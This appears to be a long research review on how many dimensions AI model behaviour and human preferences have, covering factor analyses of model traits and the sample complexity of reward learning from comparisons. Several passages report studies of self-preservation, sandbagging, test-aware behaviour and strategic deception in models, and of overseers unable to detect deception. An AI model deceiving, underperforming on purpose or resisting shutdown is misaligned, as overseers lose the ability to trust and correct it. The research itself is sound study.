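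Contreras then compared these self-descriptions with behaviour. The models wrote 2,500 answers to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of them on the same five qualities. The average correlation between self-description and human rating was 0.09. Unreliable ratings cannot explain this, because the human ratings had an average correlation of 0.51 with ratings by AI judges. Self-descriptions matched human ratings best for verbosity, with a correlation of 0.40. For guardedness the correlation was −0.14, even though people rated guardedness most reliably. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it as much more guarded.

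The five factors therefore describe how models talk about themselves and are little evidence of the dimension of their behaviour. Developers cannot replace behavioural tests with a questionnaire, however consistent the answers are.

### Why the counts differ

| Study | Rows of the table | Columns | Result | How the number was chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrova and Burden | 24 models | 37 behaviours | 1 | Parallel analysis |
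| *Safety, or Just Capability?* | 18 models | Agent-safety and capability scores | 0 | Parallel analysis on ranks |
| Zhang and colleagues | 61 configurations of 16 models | Harmful requests in ten languages | 1 | Ratio of first factor to second |
| Domingues and colleagues | 104 fine-tunes | 8 bad behaviours | 1.63 | Participation ratio |
| Hunter and colleagues | 73 to 89 versions of each of three models | 19 traits | 3 | Parallel analysis, in two of the three models |
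| Contreras | Repeated answers from 25 models | 240 questionnaire items | 5 | Fit, replication and ease of interpretation |

The numbers in this table come from different measures, so they cannot be compared directly. The participation ratio measures how evenly the variance is spread, whereas parallel analysis counts the components that explain more variance than expected by chance. Petrova and Burden found one factor, but the participation ratio of their component shares is between 2.5 and 2.7, a higher effective dimension than the 1.63 of Domingues and colleagues. Conversely, Kaiser's rule, which keeps components with more than the average variance of 1, would keep only one from the fine-tunes, because the second has 9.8% of the variance of eight tests, or 0.78.

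The choice of rule can change the number of factors found in the same dataset. Parallel analysis suggested 19 factors for Contreras's questionnaire, but Contreras judged that it was picking up minor quirks of measurement and compared solutions with five to nine factors instead. In Hunter and colleagues' data, parallel analysis supported three factors for two models and four for the third. When restricted to the 14 to 18 successful fine-tuning runs per model, it supported only one or two, partly because chance produces larger components when there are fewer rows.

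The source of the differences between rows matters more. All 13 datasets in the fine-tuning study were meant to cause misalignment, so they pushed the models in broadly the same direction, and centring then removed many of the differences between them. Hunter and colleagues set out to push models in 24 different directions and, unsurprisingly, found more factors. Finished models differ in capability and in their developers' effort, both of which raise many scores at once.

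Noise can also hide a factor. Zhang and colleagues simulated models whose refusals depended on a single factor. With one response per request, the first component accounted for only 24% of the variance. With ten, it accounted for 73%, and with thirty, more than 85%. A study that samples each model only once or twice can therefore make behaviour look more varied than it is.

The size of each table also limits how many components a study can find, to 23 for 24 models and eight for eight tests. None of these studies could have found a thousand dimensions, so their low counts aren't evidence against the figure Africa and Irving have in mind. The counts do suggest that a few dimensions are much larger than the rest.

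An analysis of test scores cannot find a dimension that no test measured, and it can miss dimensions that a single test combines. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) showed that flattering users and agreeing with their mistakes are separable inside a model. Strengthening praise did not increase sycophantic agreement. A table with one column for sycophancy would record only some mixture of the two, so it could not show that they are separable.

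### What the main factor leaves out

The effective dimension can be low even when the behaviour that matters most is completely independent of the others. Suppose 36 behaviours are perfectly correlated and a 37th, self-preservation, is uncorrelated with them. The first component has 36/37 of the variance and the second has 1/37, so the effective dimension, measured by the participation ratio, is 1.06. It would be 1 if all 37 were perfectly correlated, and the difference would be this small however dangerous self-preservation was.

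Parallel analysis would also discard the second component, because factors describe what several tests share, and only one test measures self-preservation. Adding ten more tests of attitudes to shutdown could turn self-preservation into a factor without any change in the models.

In Petrova and Burden's data, the main factor accounts for only 1% of the variation in self-preservation, 5% in sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), 13% in behaviour that depends on whether the model knows it is being tested, and 22% in accepting correction. Researchers worry about these behaviours because they could affect whether a misaligned model escapes control.

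But nearly every model scored close to full marks on the last three. When scores hardly differ, there is little variation for a factor to explain, and small grading errors make up a larger share of it. Harder tests might show whether these behaviours follow the main factor.

The evidence on deception is mixed. Petrova and Burden found that strategic deception tied for the best indicator of the general factor across finished models, but Domingues and colleagues found that deception was the behaviour that most often differed between fine-tunes with the same misalignment rate. The two studies also tested deception differently. Petrova and Burden used conversations that tempt a model to mislead people for some advantage, while Domingues and colleagues used questions from MASK, a benchmark designed to separate honesty from accuracy. Models gave deceptive answers to 40% to 70% of the MASK questions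 even before the harmful fine-tuning, whereas hostility to humans started at almost zero.

The evidence on self-preservation is more consistent. Self-preservation fell outside the main factors both across finished models and across altered versions of three models. But each study used a single measure of it, and neither shows how much of the variation those factors don't explain is real. Repeating the tests with a second set of shutdown questions would help. If the models ranked in the same order as before, self-preservation would be a stable trait with its own dimension, but a random change in the order would mean that most of the unexplained variation was noise.

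If the trait is real, better general behaviour gives no assurance about it. Suppose a developer picks a model two standard deviations above average on Petrova and Burden's general factor. Its expected score for avoiding strategic deception is about 1.9 standard deviations above average, but its expected score for accepting shutdown is 0.2 below average. Comparisons that improve only the general factor would not change how readily the model accepts shutdown.

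## How many comparisons does a preference with many dimensions need?

The number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to the number of dimensions if people's preferences are a weighted sum of known features and the pairs of answers differ on all of those features. By a rough calculation, 400 comparisons per dimension are enough to estimate the gap between two answers' scores to within about 0.1. That comes to 4,000 comparisons for ten dimensions and 400,000 for a thousand. If either condition fails, the number can be far higher, and sometimes no amount of data is enough.

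### Four hundred per dimension

If n people compare two answers that people find about equally good, the share who choose answer A has a standard error of 1/(2√n). The Bradley–Terry curve has a slope of 1/4 at a tie, so the error in the score gap is four times as large, or 2/√n. The squared error is 4/n. With 400 comparisons, this is 0.01, so the typical error in the gap is 0.1, enough to turn a 50% chance of being chosen into 52.5%.

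Now suppose the score is a weighted sum of d features, and let x be the list of d differences between the features of two answers. Statisticians measure how much a comparison narrows down the weights by its Fisher information, which for the Bradley–Terry model is

p(1 − p) xxᵀ

Here p is the chance that a judge picks answer A, and xxᵀ is a d-by-d table of the products of the differences. The factor p(1 − p) is 1/4 at a tie and only 0.01 when 99% of people would make the same choice, because a nearly certain choice reveals little. With n near-tied comparisons, the total information is (n/4)Σ, where Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the pairs. In large samples, the inverse of the information gives the variances of the estimated weights, (4/n)Σ⁻¹. The mean squared error in the score gaps, averaged over the pairs in the data, is then

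trace(Σ × (4/n)Σ⁻¹) = 4d/n

Setting this equal to 0.01 gives n = 400d.

A tie is informative only if the two answers differ. Two almost identical answers also tie, but their x is close to zero, so comparing them reveals almost nothing. Comparing a blunt, accurate answer with a kind, vague one is much more useful, because the judge has to weigh accuracy against kindness.

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, proved that when each of d items has its own score, no method can beat a worst-case rate of d/n by more than a constant factor. Maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit a Bradley–Terry model, achieves this rate. Asking for numerical ratings instead of comparisons could change the constant but not the rate. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give the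 same rate for scores that are weighted sums of features. They also cover judges who rank several answers at once. Their guarantee depends on the number of rankings, so the 21 pairs in a ranking of seven answers don't count as 21 separate comparisons.

### Careless judges

The Bradley–Terry model already allows for some randomness in people's choices, but judges also misread answers and click the wrong button. If 30% of the recorded choices are reversed at random, the curve that links score gaps to choice probabilities is only 0.4 times as steep, and a near-tied comparison provides only 0.4², or 0.16, times as much information. The number of comparisons needed per dimension then rises from 400 to 2,500.

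Another way to see the cost is to count bits. If a label is right with probability q, it carries at most

1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits. A label that is always right carries one bit, one that is right 70% of the time carries at most 0.12, and one that is right 60% of the time carries at most 0.03. In the earlier example of a model with a million candidate notions of good behaviour, twenty error-free comparisons could pick out the right one. With 70% accuracy it would take at least 170, and with 60% about 690. That is still a small number, so noise alone doesn't rule out the hope that a little data can select something the model already knows.

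### When only a few features matter

A reward model built on a language model may use 4,096 features, and at 400 comparisons each it would need 1.6 million. But perhaps people care about only a few of them. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, give the example of someone choosing a smartphone mainly by its price, camera and interface. If only k of the d weights differ from zero, they prove that the best possible squared error is proportional to

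k log(d/k) / n

With k = 10 and d = 4,096, the numerator is about 60, so the rate is 68 times better than d/n. If the constant were the same as before, 24,000 comparisons would be enough. The logarithm appears because we don't know which features matter. There are about 4 × 10²⁹ ways to choose ten features from 4,096, and the logarithm of that number is 68, close to the 60 in the formula.

The constant may differ. With the constants that Yao and colleagues prove, a typical case would need about 8 million comparisons to guarantee a squared error of 0.01 with 95% probability. This worst-case guarantee is probably very loose, but it means that the 24,000 figure illustrates the rate and is not an estimate of how many comparisons to collect.

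The best rate also comes from a method that is too slow to run, because it tries every set of k features. A practical alternative penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes most weights to zero. It achieves a rate of k log d / n, which is nearly as good, if the data meets a further condition on how the features vary together. Without that condition, guaranteeing half the squared error takes four times as much data instead of twice as much.

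Sparsity also depends on how the network records its features. Suppose people care only about honesty, but the network spreads honesty over 2,000 of its 4,096 numbers. The preference then has one dimension but isn't sparse in the network's features, so this method would not help much. A developer who already knew the honesty direction could estimate its weight from 400 comparisons. As with the earlier bound on trained parameters, knowing the direction before looking at the data makes a great difference.

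### Scores that are not weighted sums

People may like more detail up to a point and then find it tiresome, or like jokes in some conversations and not others. A weighted sum can capture this only if someone has supplied the right features. Otherwise the reward model must also learn the shape of the preference, and the number of comparisons it needs grows much faster with dimension.

If all we know is that the score can't change faster than some fixed rate, we can estimate it by dividing the feature space into cells and averaging the judgements in each. Halving the error requires cells half as wide, so a space with d dimensions needs 2^d times as many cells. The noise in each cell must also be halved, which takes four times as many judgements per cell. The data therefore has to grow by a factor of 2^(d+2), which is 16 for two dimensions and 4,096 for ten.

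The general rate for the typical error is n^(−α/(2α+d)), where α measures smoothness (α = 1 in the example above). In *Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2024) prove this rate for one part of their problem, learning how an agent's actions change its surroundings. Their guarantee for using a neural network to learn a reward from comparisons is slower, n^(−α/(2α+2d)). The table shows how much more data each rate requires to halve the typical error when α = 1.

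| Dimensions | Weighted sum of known features | General rate | Guarantee for comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times | 16 times | 64 times |
| 10 | 4 times | 4,096 times | 4.2 million times |

Smoothness helps a great deal. With ten dimensions and α = 10, the last two factors fall to 8 and 16. Li, Ji and colleagues regard their result as good news, because d in the guarantee for comparisons is the number of features the reward depends on, and the ambient dimension hardly matters. They think this explains why a small set of human judgements can be enough to fine-tune a large model.

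The shape of the preference can therefore matter more than the number of dimensions. A well-funded developer could collect the 400,000 comparisons needed for a thousand-dimensional preference that is a weighted sum of known features, but a ten-dimensional preference of unknown and irregular shape could need more comparisons than anyone will ever collect.

### Directions the data hardly covers

The figure of 4d/n applies only to error averaged over the same kind of pairs as the data. The matrix Σ, which describes how the paired answers differ, cancelled out of the calculation only because the error was averaged this way. Shah and colleagues; Zhu, Jordan and Jiao; and Yao and colleagues all state their d/n and sparse rates for this kind of error.

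For the weights themselves, Σ does not cancel. Let λ be the average squared difference between paired answers along one of the main axes of the data. The squared error of the weight on that axis is about

4 / (nλ)

so the number of comparisons needed grows as 1/λ. Suppose that paired answers typically differ by 1 unit in friendliness but only 0.1 in candour about mistakes, and that the two qualities vary independently. Then λ is 1 for friendliness and 0.01 for candour. Estimating the weight on friendliness to within 0.1 takes 400 comparisons, but candour takes 40,000. If the answers never differ in candour, λ is zero and every possible weight fits the data equally well. The questionnaire with a single bluntness dial was a case of this, because the data varied in one direction out of a hundred.

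A test on more pairs of the same kind would not reveal the problem. If the weight on candour is wrong by 1, the score gap in a typical pair is wrong by only 0.1. But if further training produces answers that differ by 5 units in candour, the same mistake shifts the gap by 5 points, which is enough to turn an even choice into a 99% preference.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao construct a case with only four possible answers in which a model that always picks the answer with the highest estimated score falls short of the best answer by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it learns from. Answers that the data covers poorly are the most likely to have scores that are much too high by chance, so picking the highest score favours them.

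Their remedy is pessimism. For each way the model might behave, they consider every set of weights that is reasonably consistent with the data and take the lowest expected score. They then choose the behaviour whose lowest score is highest. In the four-answer case, the shortfall now shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In general it is at most proportional to

Λ √(d/n)

where Λ measures coverage. If the best behaviour lies a distance a from a reference point along an axis with variance λ, that axis adds a²/λ to Λ². Good coverage means that Λ is small. The number of comparisons needed for a given shortfall grows as dΛ², so if Λ rises from 2 to 20, the developer needs a hundred times as much data. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao also prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

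This condition only requires the data to cover the best behaviour, or another that the developer would be happy with. The data doesn't have to cover every way of going wrong, because a pessimistic method avoids behaviour that the data covers poorly. However, this means it also avoids good behaviour that the data doesn't cover. Developers already do something similar when they penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour during training, and the theory gives a reason for that practice. Exact pessimism is hard to apply to a neural network, so in practice developers have to approximate it.

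### Getting the order right

Often a reward model only has to rank answers correctly, and a rough estimate may be enough for that. If one answer's true score is 2 points higher than another's, the estimated gap can be wrong by 1 point without reversing the order. At that level of accuracy, the formula gives about ten comparisons per dimension instead of 400, even after allowing for the fact that lopsided choices provide less information.

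In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) make this precise with two quantities, margin and connectivity. The margin is the true gap between two answers' scores. Connectivity measures how well the comparisons pin down scores on the test answers. It is the smallest value of a ratio that can be computed for any two candidate reward models. The numerator is the mean squared difference between the gaps the two models predict on the compared pairs, and the denominator is how much their disagreement varies over the test answers. Connectivity is close to zero if two models can agree on all the compared pairs and still disagree on the test answers. When scores are weighted sums, it is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, which corresponds to the direction the comparisons cover worst.

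For any gap size g, the share of test pairs that the reward model ranks correctly is at least

(share of pairs with a true gap of at least g) − constant × complexity / (g² × connectivity)

Here "complexity" covers the flexibility of the reward model and shrinks as the data grows.

The name comes from an older version of the problem, in which every item has its own score. The comparisons can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each item and a line between any two that someone has compared. If the graph falls into two separate parts, the data cannot show how the scores in one part relate to those in the other. Even when the graph is connected, the choice of pairs can be inefficient. For 100 items with similar scores, comparing each item only with its neighbours in a chain takes about 34 times as many comparisons as spreading them evenly over all the pairs, for the same overall accuracy.

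Pukdee and colleagues measured both quantities on real data. They trained four reward models, each on 10,000 comparisons from a different public dataset. Each model was a weighted sum of fixed features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested all four on the same general requests from UltraFeedback, using another reward model to supply the correct answers.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
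|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, the two safety-focused datasets, had good margins but low connectivity to the general requests, and they performed worst. SHP had the best connectivity but the smallest margins. This pattern fits the theory, but four datasets that also differ in subject and quality are a weak test of it. PKU-SafeRLHF, for instance, had about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity but slightly higher accuracy. The results show that 10,000 comparisons, fewer than three for each of the 4,096 features, can be enough for a useful ranking.

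In simulations, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but not always good when connectivity was high. Choosing pairs to raise connectivity helped only when the margins were already large.

All of these results assume that people's choices fit the Bradley–Terry model. If they don't, more data brings the reward model closer to the best approximation, which may still be wrong. Pukdee and colleagues simulated choices that no set of scores could reproduce. After 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were still off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 points in a similar simulation where the choices did fit the model.

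### Choosing which pairs to compare

The discussion so far has assumed that the developer doesn't choose the pairs. A developer who can choose each pair based on earlier answers can learn the preference from far fewer comparisons, at least if the judges make no mistakes.

Each error-free comparison cuts the space of possible weights in two with a flat plane and shows which side the true weights are on. Cutting-plane methods pick pairs whose plane passes near the middle of the remaining region, so that either answer removes a large part of it. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) applies this approach to decisions about heart transplants. It also gives a lower limit. Finding the weights to within ε takes a number of questions at least proportional to

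d log(1/ε)

With random, noisy comparisons, each additional decimal place of accuracy multiplies the number of comparisons needed by 100. Under this limit, each additional decimal place adds only a fixed number of comparisons per dimension. The total is still proportional to d, so a thousand dimensions need far more comparisons than ten, even when the comparisons are chosen well.

Low dimension can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed to rank a fixed set of items. Shah and colleagues describe a model that Jamieson and Nowak studied in 2011, in which each item is a point in a low-dimensional space and preferences depend on distances from a fixed reference point. Suppose people prefer the item nearer to that point. A thousand items have about 2^8,529 possible orders, so sorting them with no such structure takes at least 8,530 comparisons in the worst case. If the space has ten dimensions,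 at most about 2^168 of those orders are possible. If each comparison could rule out half of the remaining orders, 168 comparisons would be enough.

Human error removes much of this advantage. As the region of possible weights shrinks, the questions that divide it become closer calls, which people answer least consistently. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a near-tied choice provides at most the Fisher information given above, so the number of comparisons needed for high accuracy again grows as 1/ε².

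Choosing which answers to pair still helps with coverage. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao suggest comparing the answers whose difference the existing data covers worst. In the earlier example, a developer who deliberately paired answers that differed by 1 unit in candour would need 400 comparisons instead of 40,000 to learn candour's weight.

This works only if such pairs exist. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) assumes that for any direction there is a prompt and a pair of responses that differ in approximately that direction. This assumption is reasonable in an impossibility proof, because anything impossible with a free choice of questions is also impossible with a restricted choice. But a developer needs actual responses to compare. If the model never produces an answer that is candid about its mistakes, the developer has to write one or find another model that does, and must first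 have thought of varying candour.

A common way to make pairs is to sample N answers, take the best and pair it with one of the others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, show that N affects margin and connectivity in opposite ways. In the version that is easiest to analyse, the rejected answer is a fresh random sample, and the learned score of an answer better than a fraction F of the others is approximately

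(N − 1) log F

up to a constant. Between an answer at the 90th percentile and one at the median, the gap is 0.6 points when N is 2 and 4.1 points when N is 8. But a larger N also means that mediocre answers rarely win. When N is 2, a quarter of the pairs contain two answers from the bottom half. When N is 8, only one pair in 256 does, so the data contains little about how to tell a poor answer from a terrible one. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when human judgements are scarce, and a smaller one when judgements are cheap and generating answers is the bottleneck.

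### Substituting cheaper judges

The price of each comparison matters as well as the number. Expert judgements on medicine or law are expensive, while judgements from students or other AI models are cheap and plentiful. Zhu, de Souza and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* that even an infinite number of cheap judgements can, on their own, at best teach a model to satisfy the students or models that made them. They then work out when cheap judgements can reduce the number of expert ones needed.

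The most important condition is that both kinds of judge group cases in the same way. In the paper's example, a student doctor and an experienced one both see that two young patients with morning headaches have the same complaint. The student attributes it to stress, but the experienced doctor knows that morning headaches can be a sign of something serious. A model can learn the grouping from the student and needs the experienced doctor only to correct the advice for each group. If the student's possible advice includes everything the experienced doctor might recommend, and two further technical conditions hold, the correction is a function on a low-dimensional space, and the model needs far fewer expert judgements to learn it.

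The condition fails if the cheap judges treat cases the same way when an expert would distinguish them. No correction to the student's advice can then recover the difference, because it would have to turn the same advice into two different pieces of advice. Cheap judges may fail in this way on the cases that matter most for overseeing advanced models, since they may be unable to tell an honest answer from a skilful deception.

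### Where the figure of 20 billion comes from

The forum post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* gives a very different estimate. It argues that learning human values would take at least 20 billion demonstrations if they have a thousand dimensions, and about 1/200 as many if they have ten. It concludes that alignment is feasible only if values are low-dimensional.

The calculation uses a theorem by Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They consider a learner that watches an expert perform a task, such as driving, and tries to do equally well according to the expert's unstated goals. The goals are a weighted sum of k features. The theorem says that, to come within ε of the expert's total reward with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to watch

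m ≥ [2k / (ε(1 − γ))²] × log(2k/δ)

demonstrations. The discount factor γ sets how much later steps count. With γ = 0.99, the task effectively lasts about 100 steps.

The post uses ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and two values of γ, which give these results:

| | 10 dimensions | 1,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 1.2 million | 212 million |
| γ = 0.99 | 120 million | 21.2 billion |

The 20 billion figure therefore comes from the longer task, and the exact ratio between the two columns is 177. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it.

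In the theorem, an ε of 0.1 is a tolerance of 0.1%, not 10% as the post describes it, because each step can earn a reward of up to 1 and the total can reach 100 when γ = 0.99. A tolerance of 10% would be ε = 10, which reduces the number of comparisons for a thousand dimensions from 21 billion to 2.1 million, and the number for ten dimensions to 12,000.

The post also treats the number as a minimum, but Abbeel and Ng prove only that this many demonstrations "suffices". Their own assumptions allow a much smaller number. The factor of k appears because they require the learner's averages on all k features, taken together as a point in space, to lie close to the expert's. But they also assume that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. The difference in total reward can then be no larger than the difference on the single worst feature. A learner that keeps this worst difference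 small needs only

m ≥ [2 / (ε(1 − γ))²] × log(2k/δ)

by the same use of Hoeffding's inequality. With the post's original settings, this gives 21 million demonstrations for a thousand dimensions and 12 million for ten. The ratio of 177 has become 1.8.

Finally, the theorem is about matching an expert's performance from demonstrations, not comparisons. Abbeel and Ng stress that their method may never recover the expert's actual goals. Applying what people value to new situations requires knowing the weights themselves, so the coverage of the data matters again.

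The post also suggests a test of whether values are low-dimensional. If they have about ten dimensions, predictions of people's choices should improve quickly with more comparisons and then level off at around 150 comparisons. But under the d/n rate, the squared error keeps halving each time the data doubles, so the curve has no such bend. With ten dimensions and 150 near-tied comparisons, the typical error in a score gap is still about half a point. A smooth curve would therefore not be evidence that values have many dimensions.

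## How many dimensions do recorded human preferences have?

In typical preference data, 32 readable features recover about two thirds of what a reward model can predict. Methods that fit each person separately often use 2 to 16 numbers per person to describe how people differ. Both results come mostly from comparisons of ordinary chatbot answers and summaries, so they are weak evidence that people's values are simple.

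### Two different counts

The number of ways people differ is separate from the number of features one person's judgement depends on. Suppose each person's score for an answer is a weighted sum of features, and a table lists everyone's weights, with a row for each person and a column for each feature. A person's judgement depends on the features with non-zero weights in their row. The number of ways people differ is the number of independent directions in which the rows vary.

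The number of features a judgement depends on can be large while the number of ways people differ is small, or the reverse. If a thousand judges all weigh the same 50 features in the same way, they don't differ at all, but a developer still has 50 weights to learn. If each judge cares about only one feature, and the group as a whole cares about 50, each judgement depends on a single feature but the judges' weights vary in 49 directions.

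### Features that predict choices

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for readable features in seven preference datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. They used a standard text model to turn each answer into 1,536 numbers, and for each pair of answers they subtracted one set of numbers from the other. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each difference as a combination of 32 features, about four of which are active for any one pair. A language model described each feature in words, such as "uses emojis".

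On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, these features scored 0.672 on average, and a fine-tuned reward model scored 0.766. The features also seem to reflect people's reasons. In one dataset, annotators explained some of their choices, and 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33% for four inactive features picked at random.

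Movva and colleagues set the number of features at 32 rather than measuring it. They chose 32 because larger numbers produced overlapping features and barely improved prediction, and they expect more varied datasets to need more.

The count also depends on which answers people get to compare. Movva and colleagues distinguish measurable preferences, the ways the paired answers differ, from expressed preferences, the differences that predict people's choices. In two of their datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, annotators received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model refused. Community Alignment's answers came from one model instructed to express diverse values, and they differed more in content.

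Yao and colleagues tested their sparse method on real comparisons, using 2,048 features from a small Llama model. With 800 comparisons from the rm-static dataset, the method kept 92 features (about 4.5%). With 3,200 comparisons, it kept 154 (7.5%). A second dataset gave similar figures. The sparsity penalty raised accuracy by at least 3%, except when they trained the whole network, where the gain was only 0.9%. The number of features rose partly because they weakened the penalty as the data grew, so neither 92 nor 154 is an estimate of how many features people care about.

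Even fewer dimensions can be enough for a narrow task. In *SpeechCritic* (2026), raters compared speech samples on five qualities and also chose the better one overall. The five ratings predicted the majority's overall choice with 92.1% accuracy, and giving each quality its own weight worked no better than counting them equally. But raters who like a sample may rate it higher on all five qualities, and the ratings would then predict the overall choice even if that choice depended on something else. *SpeechCritic* also warns that the five qualities may not be exhaustive.

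### Principal components

In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) took 550,000 comparisons and, for each one, subtracted a reward model's features for the rejected answer from its features for the chosen answer. They found the principal components of these differences and used each component as a scoring rule. A Gemma model with 2 billion parameters has 2,048 components, and they kept the first 100 because adding more did not help.

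The method adapted to a new "user" by testing every component on a few examples and giving more weight to those that predicted the choices better. Each "user" was a benchmark category, such as humour or scientific rigour. With five examples per category, average accuracy on one benchmark rose from 71.4% to 90.0%. On another, with 15 examples per category, it rose from 73.3% to 81.4%. A larger Llama model improved from 84.4% to 93.1% on the first benchmark and from 87.1% to 88.5% on the second.

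With Gemma, a hundred random directions, weighted in the same way as the components, reached 84.8% on the first benchmark and gave 72% of the improvement that the components did. Having many scoring rules and a few examples for choosing among them seems to have mattered more for Gemma than finding the natural dimensions of preference. With Llama, random directions helped less and sometimes reduced accuracy.

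There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that the components describe preferences. If z is the difference between the chosen and rejected answers' features, principal component analysis depends on z only through the products zzᵀ. Had every judge made the opposite choice, each z would become −z, but

(−z)(−z)ᵀ = zzᵀ

so the components would be exactly the same. Luo and colleagues also assume that the average difference is zero, or subtract it to make it so, but that average is where a preference shared by all the judges would show up. The components therefore describe how the answers differ, and the method learns which differences people like only from the few examples for each category.

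The first component alone matched the accuracy of a trained scoring rule, with 73.5% against 73.3%. This is probably because the features came from a network that was already a reward model, so they varied most along the direction the network used for scoring.

### Prototypes and shared reward functions

Other methods start with a model of each person. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives each person an ideal point in a space of features and assumes that people prefer answers closer to their own point. Each ideal point is a mixture of K prototypes with weights that add up to 1, so K − 1 numbers describe a person. The prototypes come from everyone's data, so a new person only has to supply enough comparisons to set the weights. In the paper's analysis, once enough people have contributed, the number of comparisons needed from each person grows with K, not with the number of features.

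Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, instead learn B reward functions that everyone shares, R₁ to R_B, and give person u the score

r_u(A) = w_u1 R₁(A) + … + w_uB R_B(A)

They chose B by testing values from 2 to 50 on held-out data. The table compares each method's accuracy for new people with that of a single model for everyone.

| Study | Data | Dimensions kept | One model for everyone | Personal weights | Examples per new person |
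|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Summaries, with choices set by length | 2 | 55.4% | 91.6% | 10 |
| Bose and colleagues | Ten simulated tastes, mixed | 2 to 50 | 86.4% | 93.3% | 9 |
| Bose and colleagues | Summaries, judged by 40 workers | 2 to 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% | 50 |
| Bose and colleagues | PRISM conversations | 2 to 50 | 61.0% | 71.0% | About 4 |

The largest gain is the least informative, because the "preferences" behind it were calculated from length. In the version of the summary data that Chen and colleagues used, a majority always favoured longer summaries and a minority favoured shorter ones, so two prototypes were enough. The simulated tastes are also limited by construction, since they are mixtures of ten existing reward models and cannot vary in more than ten ways.

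On real choices between computer-generated images, Chen and colleagues needed only a single prototype to beat the previous best model. But annotators often have to follow strict rubrics, and the data then records the rubric's criteria instead of the annotators' own tastes, so Chen and colleagues don't conclude that people agree about pictures.

PRISM is better evidence, because its 1,500 participants came from 75 countries and talked to the models about subjects they chose. A ten-point gain from about four examples suggests that some differences between people are easy to detect. These differences must also be coarse, since four choices between two answers can distinguish at most 16 kinds of person.

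The number of dimensions is small partly because there is so little data per person. According to *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), the default settings are two prototypes for PAL, eight reward functions for LoRe and 16 for PReF, a similar method. Four choices from one person are too few to fit a hundred separate weights, so a method that predicts well will ignore most of the ways that person might differ from others.

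These numbers measure differences between people, and the shared part of each model is much larger. With eight reward functions and 4,096 features, LoRe has 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 shared numbers to learn, but only eight for each person. The shared reward functions mix what users have in common with where they differ, and *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) separates the two. The common part matters more to a developer who wants a model to be honest with everyone, and the number of prototypes doesn't show how complicated that part is.

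The differences in preference that researchers have named are often about layout. In the Community Alignment data, the most divisive feature by far was whether an answer used paragraphs or bulleted lists. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs, unlike the majority. Learning this preference from 16 of a person's conversations improved prediction by only 1.1%.

### What pooling hides

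Most reward models pool everyone's choices and learn a single score. This can fail even when each person has a simple ranking. Suppose a third of judges rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of judges then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a two-thirds majority means a gap of log 2, or 0.69 points, so the three gaps around the circle should add up to 2.08. But for any set of scores,

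(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) shows that pooled preferences can be impossible to reproduce with a single score even when the features distinguish the answers perfectly. It also shows that features too coarse to tell the answers apart lose information.

Averaging can also hide a second group. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) analysed human answers from the Moral Machine, a survey about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. A tendency to protect the vulnerable accounted for 59% of the comparisons and a tendency to protect people of high status accounted for 26%, but the pooled ranking did not show this division.

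### Simple preferences or simple data?

The strongest predictors in ordinary preference data are often features of presentation. On Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two anonymous models, Movva and colleagues found that headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points, after controlling for length. In Community Alignment, using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered that chance by 48 points. Such features are quick to judge, so a busy annotator can use them as a shortcut. Data from annotators who do this will look low-dimensional, even if the same people would weigh many more considerations in a decision that mattered to them.

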